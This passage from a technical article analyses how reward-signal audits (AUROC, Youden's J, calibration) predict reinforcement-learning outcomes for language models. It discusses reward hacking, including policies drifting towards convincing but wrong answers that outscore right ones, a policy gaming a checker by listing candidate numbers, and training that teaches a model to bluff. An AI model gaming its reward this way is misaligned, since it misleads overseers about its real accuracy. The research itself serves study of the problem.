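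The AUROC is also pooled over all 16,000 attempts, so some of the 0.095 gap could reflect how well each scorer separates easy tasks from hard ones, which would not help a group-based algorithm. Choosing the best of 32 is the only comparison in the table made within a task, and the scorers were nearly equal on it. A within-task AUROC for each scorer would help show how much of the gap remains when task difficulty is held fixed.

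A third scorer behaved like B. Its best-of-n gain was comparable to that of the final SWE-RM scorer, but its AUROC was lower and its calibration was worse. A policy trained with it solved 12.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench Live, a different benchmark, compared with 20.4% for a policy trained with the final scorer. On Terminal Bench, the figures were 15.0% and 31.3%. But the third scorer was trained on only 5,000 examples, compared with about 100,000 for the final one, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of AUROC either.

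Choosing a scorer by its best-of-n results can also favour one that is worse calibrated. In the test of different ratios, the scorer trained on one resolved example for every four unresolved did best at choosing among 32 attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, reaching 71.8%. The scorer trained on a two-to-one ratio reached 71.0%, but it had a higher AUROC (0.755 against 0.742) and less than half the calibration error.

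### Misordered pairs and misdirected updates

Shum and colleagues use AUROC to explain the collapse. In a fraction 1 − AUROC of right–wrong pairs, the wrong answer scores higher than the right one. They argue that each such pair produces an update that favours the wrong answer, so a low AUROC makes training unstable.

Writing the update in terms of pairs makes it possible to check this. Let $g_i$ be the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$, the direction that makes rollout i more likely. For a group of G rollouts with mean reward m,

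$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}(r_i - m)\,g_i = \frac{1}{G^2}\sum_{i<j}(r_i - r_j)(g_i - g_j).$$

GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which scales the whole group's update without changing its direction. Each pair pushes the policy towards its higher-scoring answer and away from the other, so a misordered pair does push it towards the wrong answer, as the argument claims. But the strength of the push is proportional to the gap between the two rewards, which AUROC ignores.

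In the group with one high-scoring error, 12 right–wrong pairs are in the correct order, each with a gap of 0.1, totaling 1.2. The other four pairs are misordered, each with a gap of 0.4, totaling 1.6. These four make up 25% of the pairs but 57% of the total gap, so the right answers have a negative average advantage even though AUROC is 0.75. The reverse can also happen. If one right answer scores 1.0, three score 0.4, and four wrong answers score 0.5, AUROC is only 0.25, but the right answers have a positive average advantage.

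The high-scoring error also outscores the three other wrong answers by 0.5 each. This strengthens the push towards it, but right–wrong metrics don't count those pairs. A tied right–wrong pair exerts no push, yet it still adds half a pair to 1 − AUROC.

AUROC also depends on how often each kind of answer appears in the audit. Suppose a reward ranks all answers correctly except one kind of wrong answer, which it scores above everything else. If that kind makes up a share e of the wrong answers, AUROC is 1 − e. At e = 2%, AUROC is 0.98, which few people would worry about. If half of all rollouts are wrong, this kind makes up 1% of rollouts, and about 15% of groups of 16 will contain at least one. In almost all of those groups it has the highest advantage, so training tends to make it more common. Once it makes up half of the wrong answers, AUROC is 0.5, although the reward has not changed.

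Training on a calibrated reward does not necessarily match training on correctness on average, although Shum and colleagues make a similar argument that it does. Suppose half of a policy's answers are right and the reward gives every answer 0.5. That reward is perfectly calibrated, but every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing. In GRPO, poor calibration matters only when it changes the order of the scores in a group or their relative spacing.

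### A good average with a bad tail

Papers report within-group AUROC less often than pooled AUROC, but Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) give a full distribution of it in *Hybrid Reinforcement*. They used AceMath-7B-RM, a learned scorer for mathematics, alongside a rule-based checker. They computed how well the scorer separated answers the checker accepted from those it rejected, using all the rollouts at step 250 of training on easily checked problems. They did this within each group that had both kinds of answer.

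The mean AUROC was 0.79 and the median was 0.92. About 80% of groups were above 0.7, and 56.8% were at 0.9 or higher. Another 13.7% were between 0.4 and 0.6, near the 0.5 that random ranking gives on average, and a few outliers were lower.

The low tail of the AUROC distribution matters more for training than the average suggests. After normalisation, a group that the scorer ranks backwards produces about as large an update as one it ranks perfectly. If the failures are random, many of them should cancel over thousands of prompts. If they share a cause, such as a tendency to score a particular style highly, they will all move the policy in the same direction. A distribution from one step can't distinguish these cases, but reading the answers from the worst groups or splitting AUROC by type of failure might.

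Part of the tail is probably noise, because the Qwen model in these experiments trained with only eight rollouts per prompt, and groups that small produce some low values even with a decent scorer. Errors in the reference check may explain some of the rest. On 750 answers to problems that are hard to check, one version of the rule-based checker accepted only 38.6% of right answers and another accepted 68.4%. When a checker rejects a right answer that the scorer rates highly, the disagreement is counted as the scorer's error. Such checker errors should be less common on the easily checked problems used for the AUROC figures.

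HERO, a method by Tao and colleagues, limits the scorer's influence by rescaling its scores. On easily checked problems, answers the checker rejects score between −0.05 and 0.05, and answers it accepts score between 0.95 and 1.05. The scorer can then reorder answers within each class, but it can't rank a rejected answer above an accepted one. With Qwen3-4B-Base trained on those problems, HERO averaged 62.0% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the checker alone and 56.4% for the scorer alone. However, when the checker rejects every answer in a group, the scorer alone still determines their order.

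Without that restriction, the scorer's reliability depended on the data. When the team used it as the only reward on easily checked problems, accuracy on MATH-500 rose to about 80% and stayed stable. On problems that are hard to check, the average reward climbed from below 5 to over 30 in the first 100 steps, but accuracy fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, and then to almost zero. The AUROC distribution came from easily checked problems, so it did not cover the hard-to-check problems on which the scorer failed.

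### Comparing different kinds of reward

AUROC can put a graded score and a pass-or-fail checker on the same scale. Gupta and Joshi cite such a comparison for RLPR, a method that needs a reference answer but no checker. Its reward is the average probability the model gives to the tokens of the reference answer after writing its reasoning. Against human labels on general-domain data, this reward had an AUROC of about 0.90, compared with 0.61 for a rule-based checker and 0.69 for a model-based verifier.

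The difference is large, but you can't tell from the lower AUROCs alone how often a reward ranks a wrong answer above a right one. For a pass-or-fail reward, AUROC is (1 + J)/2, so 0.61 corresponds to a Youden's J of 0.22. A checker that accepts 22% of right answers and no wrong ones would have this AUROC. It would reject the other 78% of right answers, so it would tie 78% of right–wrong pairs and misorder none. A graded score with the same AUROC and no ties would misorder 39% of pairs.

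So a reward with an AUROC of 0.61 could make the policy learn slowly or reinforce its errors. Reporting the shares of correctly ordered, tied and misordered pairs separately would show which. The RLPR figures show that a rule built for short, standardised answers can miss most of the information in free-form ones. They are weaker evidence about training, because RLPR's reward is computed from the policy's own probabilities and so changes as the policy does.

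### When agreement is perfect by construction

Some rewards have perfect agreement because the audit compares them with themselves. *ARCHER*, which trains small models to solve mathematics problems with a calculator, reports how well each part of its reward tracks the correctness of the final answer:

| Part of the reward | Correlation with correctness | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct final answer | 1.00 | 1.00 |
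| Calculator use | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Well-formed process | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Similarity to a reference solution | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Combined reward | 0.68 | 0.84 |

The first row doesn't measure reliability, because that part of the reward is the correctness indicator itself. The next three rows do, and calculator use is the most informative of the other signals.

The combined AUROC of 0.84 in the last row is puzzlingly low. The correct-answer part has a weight of 2.0, and the other three have weights of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.25. If each part is at most 1, a wrong answer can score no more than 1.75, while a right one scores at least 2.0 before any deduction for length. The AUROC should therefore be 1 unless length penalties often push right answers below wrong ones. If they do, the result suggests a problem with the penalty, although *ARCHER* presents it as support for the design.

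The same circularity is harder to spot when the reference is another learned model. *EmoReward* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains video generators to convey emotions, a task with no single right output. Its reference outcome is a score from VideoAlign, an existing model that rates video quality, motion and match to the prompt. "Reward-outcome agreement" is the share of video pairs that the training reward and VideoAlign rank in the same order. The paper calculates this share from the four videos made for each prompt, skipping pairs that VideoAlign rates equally, and averages it over prompts.

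The formula gives half credit when the training reward ties two videos. The surviving code treats ties differently and the original script is missing, so Zheng and colleagues kept the old values without recomputing them. The tie rule makes no difference for one of the seven rewards they compare, the one that uses VideoAlign alone, because its agreement is 1 by construction. They note this and add that the metric measures agreement with VideoAlign, not with human judgement or emotional quality.

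Their other results suggest that a perfect score can mean little here. Training on the original VideoAlign reward with SAGE-GRPO, one of the algorithms they tested, raised the average VideoAlign score from −1.19 to −0.83. On a separate test of whether a video matched the intended emotion better than its opposite, accuracy went from 65.5% to 61.7%. Each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 3 points, so the drop may be noise, but there is no sign of improvement.

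The shared reference also affects the paper's proposed reward, which combines seven signals and gives more weight to those that correlated with VideoAlign in an earlier run. The signal whose weight increased most, by a factor of 1.83, is partly a VideoAlign score.

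## Error rates and thresholds for pass-or-fail rewards

A pass-or-fail reward can err by rejecting a right answer or accepting a wrong one. The true positive rate (TPR, also called recall) is the share of right answers it accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Youden's J is TPR minus FPR. It is 1 if the reward makes no errors, 0 if the reward carries no information about correctness, and negative if the reward accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones.

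Precision and raw agreement are more familiar, but they also depend on how good the policy is. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right. Raw agreement, which papers often call the verifier's accuracy, is the share of all answers on which the reward matches the reference check.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 rollouts are right, and the checker has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.20.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
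| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted | 270 | 140 | 410 |
| Rejected | 30 | 560 | 590 |

J is 0.70, and raw agreement is (270 + 560)/1,000, or 0.83. Precision is 270/410, or 0.66, so about a third of the answers that earn the reward are wrong.

### Raw agreement can favour a useless checker

If the policy's accuracy changes while the checker's error rates stay the same, J doesn't move but the other two figures do:

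| Share of answers that are right | J | Raw agreement | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| 80% | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

Rising precision during training may therefore mean only that the policy has improved.

Choosing a checker by raw agreement with the reference can favor one that the policy can't learn from. When 2% of answers are right, a checker that rejects everything agrees with the reference 98% of the time. Its TPR and FPR are both 0, so its J is 0, and it gives every answer in a GRPO group the same reward, which provides no learning signal. The checker with a J of 0.70 agrees only 80% of the time on the same answers.

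Pooling prompts can inflate J, just as it can inflate AUROC. Suppose a checker accepts all eight answers to an easy prompt, seven of which are right, and rejects all eight answers to a hard prompt, one of which is right. Its J is 0.75 across the pooled answers but 0 for each prompt separately.

### From a score to a verdict

Many rewards start as a continuous score and become pass-or-fail when someone picks a cut-off and accepts every answer that scores at or above it. For example, requiring a program to pass all its unit tests sets a cut-off of 100% on the share of tests passed. Suppose four right answers score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and four wrong ones score 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1.

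| Cut-off | TPR | FPR | J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.35 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The first three cut-offs have the same J, although one rejects half the right answers and another accepts half the wrong ones. An audit should therefore report TPR and FPR as well as J.

A cut-off also discards information about order. The raw scores here have an AUROC of 0.81, but at any of the first three cut-offs it falls to 0.75. The earlier formula for a pass-or-fail reward, AUROC = (1 + J)/2, comes from comparing one right answer with one wrong answer, both drawn at random. The reward orders them correctly if it accepts the right one and rejects the wrong one, and it ties them if it accepts both or rejects both. Counting ties as half, and writing T for TPR and F for FPR,

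$$\text{AUROC} = T(1-F) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[TF + (1-T)(1-F)\big] = \frac{1+T-F}{2} = \frac{1+J}{2}.$$

A checker with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.20 orders 72% of pairs correctly, ties 26% and misorders 2%, so its AUROC is 0.85.

### Random errors shrink the advantage

J matters for training because it measures how much of the learning signal survives random errors. An error is random here if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and not on anything else about the answer. The average reward is then TPR for a right answer and FPR for a wrong one, which is the same as

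$$\mathbb{E}[r_i \mid c_i] = \text{FPR} + J c_i.$$

If $\bar c$ is the share of the group that is right, the group's mean reward m averages $\text{FPR} + J\bar c$. Subtracting it gives

$$\mathbb{E}[r_i - m \mid c_1,\dots,c_G] = J\,(c_i - \bar c).$$

The right-hand side is J times the mean-centred advantage that a perfect reward would produce. The FPR term cancels because subtracting the group mean removes any constant added to every reward. The result holds exactly for any group size, but only on average over the checker's mistakes, so a few wrong verdicts in a single group can still push the policy towards wrong answers.

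GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which also depends on the errors. Write a for the policy's accuracy on the prompt. The checker accepts a share v = FPR + Ja of answers, and in a large group the standard deviation is close to $s = \sqrt{v(1-v)}$. Compared with a perfect reward, the average advantage shrinks by a factor of

$$\frac{J\sqrt{a(1-a)}}{s},$$

which is the correlation between reward and correctness. The division can't change the sign, but it makes the size of the signal depend on the direction of the errors. Two checkers with a J of 0.70 show how much:

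| Policy's accuracy | Factor if the checker only rejects right answers (TPR 0.7, FPR 0) | Factor if it only accepts wrong answers (TPR 1, FPR 0.3) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| 50% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 90% | 0.43 | 0.82 |

On hard prompts, false positives weaken the reward signal more than false negatives do, because the few right answers get the same reward as many wrongly accepted ones. The reverse is true on easy prompts.

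### When errors slow learning and when they reverse it

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this scaling into a prediction about whole training runs. In large groups, the gap between the average advantages of right and wrong answers is J/s. For a prompt with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, their equation for accuracy is

$$\frac{da}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{s}\,a^2(1-a)^2,$$

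where η is the learning rate and t counts training steps. One factor of a(1 − a) arises because the update needs samples of both kinds of answer. The other comes from converting a change in the model's internal scores into a change in probability.

Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction. If J is positive, accuracy climbs towards 100%. If J is zero, accuracy only drifts randomly because of sampling. If J is negative, accuracy falls towards zero. Among positive values, J affects how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up, which is what the paper means by "rate, not fate". Halving J roughly doubles the number of steps needed.

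The result needs several assumptions:

- The checker's errors are random in the sense above.
- Each prompt has its own probabilities, so training on one doesn't affect the others.
- Updates are small and use fresh rollouts. Clipping then makes no difference to a first approximation.
- The policy already gets the prompt right sometimes. If it never does, there is nothing to reinforce.
- Training has no penalty for drifting from the reference model. With one, accuracy settles somewhere short of 100%, and a lower J means a lower final accuracy.

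The last condition matters in practice because standard GRPO includes such a penalty, so random errors can change the endpoint as well as the speed. The equation allows TPR and FPR to change during training, and J then gives the direction at each moment. But the experiments hold these rates fixed, as noted in *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), which adapts the sign rule to predict when training teaches a model to bluff.

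For those experiments, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems with eight rollouts per prompt and no drift penalty. They randomly flipped unit-test verdicts at chosen rates and ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps each time. Accuracy is the share of 594 validation problems solved at the first attempt.

| J | FPR | Share of right answers rejected | Final accuracy | Change from the untrained model |
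| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% | −12.6 points |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |

The direction changes where the theory predicts. The claim about a shared endpoint remains untested because the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped, as the paper acknowledges.

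Training at J = −0.1 destroyed almost all of the model's accuracy, while training at J = 0.3 gained at most 3.2 points in the same number of steps. This fits the equation less well, because the equation predicts that accuracy changes more slowly at −0.1 than at 0.3. Rad and colleagues suspect that failing policies wrote longer responses, which hit the length limit and scored zero even when they would have been right. This would have lowered J further.

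At J = 0.3, the run with only false negatives did better than the run with only false positives. The standard deviation of rewards within each group is a better explanation for this than the one Rad and colleagues offer. At 13% accuracy with groups of eight, the average advantage gap between right and wrong answers is 0.75 with only false negatives and 0.60 with only false positives. Rad and colleagues cite the difference between the runs as support for a result about the end of training, when errors should disappear faster if the checker never rejects right answers. But that result favours the checker with only false positives, which did worse.

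*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) found the same asymmetry at much lower error rates. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model and GRPO, average accuracy on six benchmarks was 48.4% with clean rewards. Rejecting 10% of right answers lowered it to 47.8%, and accepting 10% of wrong ones lowered it to 46.8%, although J is 0.90 in both cases. These are means of three runs, without intervals.

### How much random error training tolerates

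Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how much random errors hurt training at more closely spaced error rates. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, each with three unit tests, and rewarded the share of tests passed. With a set probability, they flipped every test result for every rollout in a group, drawing new flips each time a prompt came up. The flip rate is therefore both the FPR and the share of passes turned into failures, so J for the test results is 1 minus twice that rate.

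The scores below average two fixed evaluations late in training. The clean runs scored 0.890.

| Groups flipped | J | Runs | Change from clean, in points | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.9 | 3 | −0.8 | −4.3 to +2.7 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 6 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 15% | 0.7 | 4 | −0.5 | −2.7 to +1.7 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 4 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 4 | −1.4 | −3.5 to +0.8 |
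| 30% | 0.4 | 4 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 4 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |

The observed loss is under 1 point at every tested error rate through 20% and about 2 points at 30%. The intervals include losses of up to about 3 points at 20%, and larger losses at 5%, where there were fewer runs. They cover only the variation between training runs on the same 90 validation problems, not the uncertainty about new problems.

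Flipping a whole group is an unusually mild kind of error. It turns each reward r into 1 − r, which reverses every advantage exactly and leaves the standard deviation alone. At a flip rate of 20%, four groups in five push the policy the right way and one pushes it equally hard the wrong way, leaving 60% of the signal on average. (This ignores a small penalty for responses without a code block, which the flips left alone.)

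Errors that affect rollouts separately can change their order within a group, and they lowered the best score more than errors that affect whole groups. The best score was 0.900 in clean runs, 0.891 when 10% of whole groups were flipped, and 0.864 when 10% of individual rollouts were flipped. Flipping 10% of individual test results gave 0.854. J was 0.8 in all three noisy settings, but the individual-rollout and test-result settings had only two runs each.

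Plesner and colleagues also tried different rates for the two kinds of error, but their design couldn't show which is worse. For each group, one random draw decided whether to fail every answer that had passed, and another decided whether to pass every answer that had failed. If only one of these changes happens, all the rewards become equal and the group provides no training signal. If both happen, every advantage changes sign. Swapping the two error rates doesn't change the probability of either outcome.

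A wrong answer key causes the same grading error every time the prompt appears. None of these settings reproduces that, because they draw errors at random each time, so a prompt that gives the policy a wrong reward in one pass through the data will usually give it a correct one in the next.

Other models and setups vary widely in how well they tolerate random errors. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model trained on grade-school mathematics with 10% of verdicts flipped achieved 91% of the attainable gain in one run and 106% in another. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped, compared with 75.9% without flips. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. In another study they cite, which used a fixed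 training budget, a drift penalty and no clipping, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model.

### Does agreement with a stronger judge predict a better policy?

Real judges don't make errors at random. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained policies against language-model judges on medical, legal and financial questions. The judge decides whether each answer meets each item in a list of weighted criteria, and the reward combines those verdicts. Three frontier models supplied the reference verdicts for measuring each judge's agreement and also scored the trained policies.

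The table shows results for some of the 12 judges on the harder medical questions. The J values are approximate because they are calculated from rounded agreement, precision and recall. They apply to single criteria rather than whole answers.

| Judge used in training | Raw agreement | Approximate J | Score of 8B policy | Score of 1.7B policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.85 | 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
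| GPT oss 20B | 0.81 | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.79 | 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.77 | 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.52 | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| No training | – | – | 0.16 | 0.08 |

A judge's agreement with the references partly predicts how good the resulting policies are. The judge closest to chance produced some of the worst policies, and the one with the highest agreement produced some of the best. But Qwen3 8B agreed with the references far more often than Qwen3 Next 80B did, and every policy trained against it ended below its starting score, for reasons Plesner and colleagues could not find.

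How much of the variation in scores agreement can explain depends heavily on that one judge. With that judge excluded, raw agreement explained about 65% of the variation associated with the choice of judge. With it included, no measure explained more than about a tenth in the results for the 8B policy. Balanced accuracy was one of the best measures there, and for a pass-or-fail verdict it equals (1 + J)/2, so J explained no more.

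These comparisons have no controlled repeats with different random seeds, so they have no intervals showing how much results vary by chance between training runs. Small gaps in the table, such as 0.28 against 0.29, mean little. Agreement on the hard questions was measured on only 20 tasks. The reference models are also fallible. On one set of medical criteria, pairs of them agreed 84% to 91% of the time.

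### What a pass mark can justify

A threshold at J = 0 has the best support. If the whole confidence interval for within-group J lies at or below zero, more training on that reward is unlikely to help and may do harm. If the whole interval lies above zero and the errors are random, the average update on the current answers shifts probability towards the right ones. The interval can be wide when right answers are scarce. In an audit of 800 rollouts with 2% right, the TPR is estimated from only 16 answers. An estimated J of 0.70 would then have a margin of about ±0.15, even before allowing for correlation between rollouts of the same prompt.

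A positive J doesn't guarantee progress if errors depend on the content of the answer. In the earlier example of the policy that learned to list candidate numbers, J fell from 0.97 to 0.14 but stayed positive, yet accuracy dropped from 38% to 27%.

Thresholds on raw agreement transfer even less well, because very different checkers can have the same agreement. Agreement of 81% means a J of 0.62 if half the answers are right, but a J of 0 if 81% of the answers are wrong and the checker rejects everything. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which judges with accuracy of 81% or lower made a policy worse and those with 92% or higher improved it. But on the medical questions, a judge with 65% agreement raised the 8B policy's score from 0.16 to 0.29.

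*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* directly tests a minimum agreement rate for choosing a judge. Across all three subjects, policies trained with the cheapest judge that had at least 80% agreement scored on average 0.027 below the best available. With no minimum, the gap was 0.028. Always using Gemma 4 26B cut the gap to 0.010, but the team picked that judge after seeing the training results.

A developer can still set a threshold for one setup by training with several injected error rates and seeing which drops in score are acceptable, but the threshold applies only to errors like the injected ones. In the coding experiments of *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, flipping whole groups at a J of 0.4 lowered the best score by 2.0 points, while flipping individual rollouts at a J of 0.8 lowered it by 3.6.

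## What observed agreement predicts about optimisation

A high AUROC or Youden's J from an audit of the starting policy describes the answers it gives before training. Training changes how often each answer appears, and a simple model of that change shows how much of the audit still applies afterwards.

### The slope of correctness is a covariance

Take a single prompt, and let $\pi_0(y)$ be the starting policy's probability of answer y. Under optimisation pressure λ, the model multiplies each probability by $e^{\lambda r(y)}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1:

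$$\pi_\lambda(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\lambda r(y)}}{Z(\lambda)}, \qquad Z(\lambda) = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{\lambda r(y)}.$$

At λ = 0 this is the starting policy, and as λ grows the high-reward answers take over. The formula comes from a common training objective, which is expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

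$$\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

If the penalty has weight 1/λ, then $\pi_\lambda$ is the best possible policy. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) start from this standard result in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. A λ of 10 corresponds to a penalty weight of 0.1, and a λ of 40 to 0.025.

Whether a given answer is right doesn't depend on λ, so expected correctness changes only because the probabilities do. The derivative of log Z is the average reward, which gives

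$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\log \pi_\lambda(y) = r(y) - \mathbb{E}_\lambda[r].$$

An answer becomes more likely if it scores above the current average. Multiplying both sides by $\pi_\lambda(y)\,c(y)$ and summing over answers gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\mathbb{E}_\lambda[c] = \mathbb{E}_\lambda\big[c\,(r - \mathbb{E}_\lambda[r])\big] = \text{Cov}_\lambda(r, c).$$

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) derive a more general version of this identity for methods that sample several answers and use the reward to choose one. They look for the best pressure at the point where the slope is zero.

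Writing a for the current share of right answers, the covariance is

$$\text{Cov}_\lambda(r,c) = a(1-a)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{right}} - \bar r_{\text{wrong}}\big),$$

where the bars are average rewards under the current policy. So correctness rises as long as right answers score higher on average than wrong ones. Replacing c with r in the identity shows that expected reward has slope $\text{Var}_\lambda(r)$, which is never negative. The reward therefore keeps rising whichever way correctness goes.

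A passive audit measures the covariance at λ = 0, which is only the initial slope.

### From 98% correct to 12%

Suppose a prompt has three kinds of answer. Right answers start with probability 0.40 and earn a reward of 0.8. Ordinary wrong answers start with probability 0.599 and earn a reward of 0.2. Polished wrong answers start with probability 0.001 but look convincing enough to earn a reward of 1.0.

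| λ | Right | Polished wrong | Expected reward | AUROC under current policy | KL from start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.001 | 0.44 | 0.998 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.00 | 1.27 |
| 30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 3.23 |
| 40 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 5.84 |

The passive AUROC is nearly perfect, and at first optimisation improves correctness, as such a high score would suggest. Pressure removes the ordinary wrong answers, and correctness peaks at 97.9% when λ is about 9.4. By then, polished answers make up three-quarters of the remaining wrong answers, so wrong answers earn the same average reward as right ones, 0.8. Further pressure mostly replaces right answers with polished wrong ones.

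The polished answers barely affect the initial slope, which is 0.1437 with them and would be 0.1440 if they were ordinary wrong answers. But each extra unit of λ multiplies the ratio of polished to right answers by $e^{0.2}$, or about 1.22, so after 40 units the ratio is nearly 3,000 times its starting value.

AUROC under the current policy falls below 0.5 at a λ of about 8, slightly before correctness peaks. An audit during training could therefore give an early warning, but only if it included enough wrong answers to estimate AUROC, and about 98% of answers are right at that point. The average reward can also indicate the problem. No right answer scores above 0.8, so an average of 0.82 means that some wrong answers score higher than any right answer.

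A pass-or-fail reward can't produce this reversal under reweighting, because every accepted answer gets the same weight. Wrong answers that pass can still spread in real training, where the policy may learn to favour some accepted answers over others.

The curve in the example has one peak. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that such curves have at most one turning point for any bounded true reward, but the theorem is too strong as stated. If the example had a fourth kind of answer, correct and scoring 1.2, with a starting probability of one in a billion, correctness would peak and collapse much as before, then climb back above 99% by λ = 100. Correctness does have a single peak if the share of correct answers at each reward level rises and then falls only once as reward increases. Without some such condition, correctness can recover after a decline and then decline again.

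### An audit can miss the answers that later dominate

The starting policy does contain all the information needed to predict this collapse. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove an identity that, in the notation used here, is

$$\mathbb{E}_\lambda[c] - \mathbb{E}_0[c] = \text{Cov}_0\!\left(c,\; \frac{e^{\lambda r}}{\mathbb{E}_0[e^{\lambda r}]}\right).$$

The right-hand side uses only the starting policy, so under this model a large enough passive sample would give the entire curve. But the exponential weight makes the estimate depend on the highest-scoring answers, however rare they are.

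In the example, a sample of 300 answers has a 74% chance of containing no polished ones. The estimated share of correct answers would then rise towards 100% as λ increases, although the true share at λ = 40 is 12%. If the sample contained one polished answer, such answers would seem more than three times as common as they are, and the estimated share correct at λ = 20 would be 69% instead of the true 88%. A 95% chance of seeing at least one polished answer requires about 3,000 answers to this one prompt.

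Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest using their identity to choose between reward models before any training. They report that estimates of reward gain usually stabilised with fewer than 1,000 answers per prompt, and more slowly when the penalty was weak. But a stable estimate can still be wrong. A sample of 1,000 would contain no polished answers 37% of the time, and the resulting curve would still look stable. In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. A sample of that size would contain about 13 polished answers on average, but most audits couldn't check that many answers per prompt against a reference.

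### Correlated proxies

Agreement on the starting policy may still guarantee something when combined with a limit on how far the policy moves. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) make this precise in *Correlated Proxies*. They call a reward a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward on the behaviour of a chosen base policy. They define reward hacking as what happens when a policy optimised for the proxy ends up with less true reward than the base policy had. This standard is looser than the one Skalse and colleagues set, under which almost no imperfect reward is safe. In the example, the policy at λ = 30 is not hacking by this definition, because it is still better than the starting policy.

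Their main theorem gives a lower bound on true reward. For one prompt, with correctness as the true reward and ρ as the correlation on the starting policy, the bound is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]-\mathbb{E}_0[c]}{\sigma_c} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\mathbb{E}_0[r]}{\sigma_r} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}\right).$$

Here $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_r$ are standard deviations under the starting policy, and the chi-squared divergence is

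$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \frac{(\pi(y)-\pi_0(y))^2}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The inequality holds for any policy that can produce only answers the starting policy could also produce. It doesn't depend on the reweighting model or the training algorithm.

The bound is tight in the three-answer example, where ρ is 0.996. At λ = 10 it guarantees that at least 94.7% of answers are right, and the true figure is 97.8%. At λ = 40 it guarantees only 11.8%, which is also the true figure. The bound is close to the true figure because the polished answers account for almost all of the variation in reward that correctness doesn't explain. A correlation of 0.996 is therefore compatible with accuracy as low as 11.8% at λ = 40, and the weak guarantee there isn't just the result of a loose bound.

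Using the bound requires knowing ρ, and estimating it runs into the same sampling problem. If an audit's sample contains none of the polished answers, it has only two reward values, one for right answers and one for wrong, so the estimate of ρ is exactly 1. The divergence term is then zero, and so is the penalty Laidlaw and colleagues recommend, which is proportional to $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$.

The bound also can't guarantee improvement. For every correlation strictly between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case where some policy is better by both the proxy and the true reward, yet the bound is never positive. Staying close to the base policy is still safe in such a case.

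### A small average error can mean a large loss

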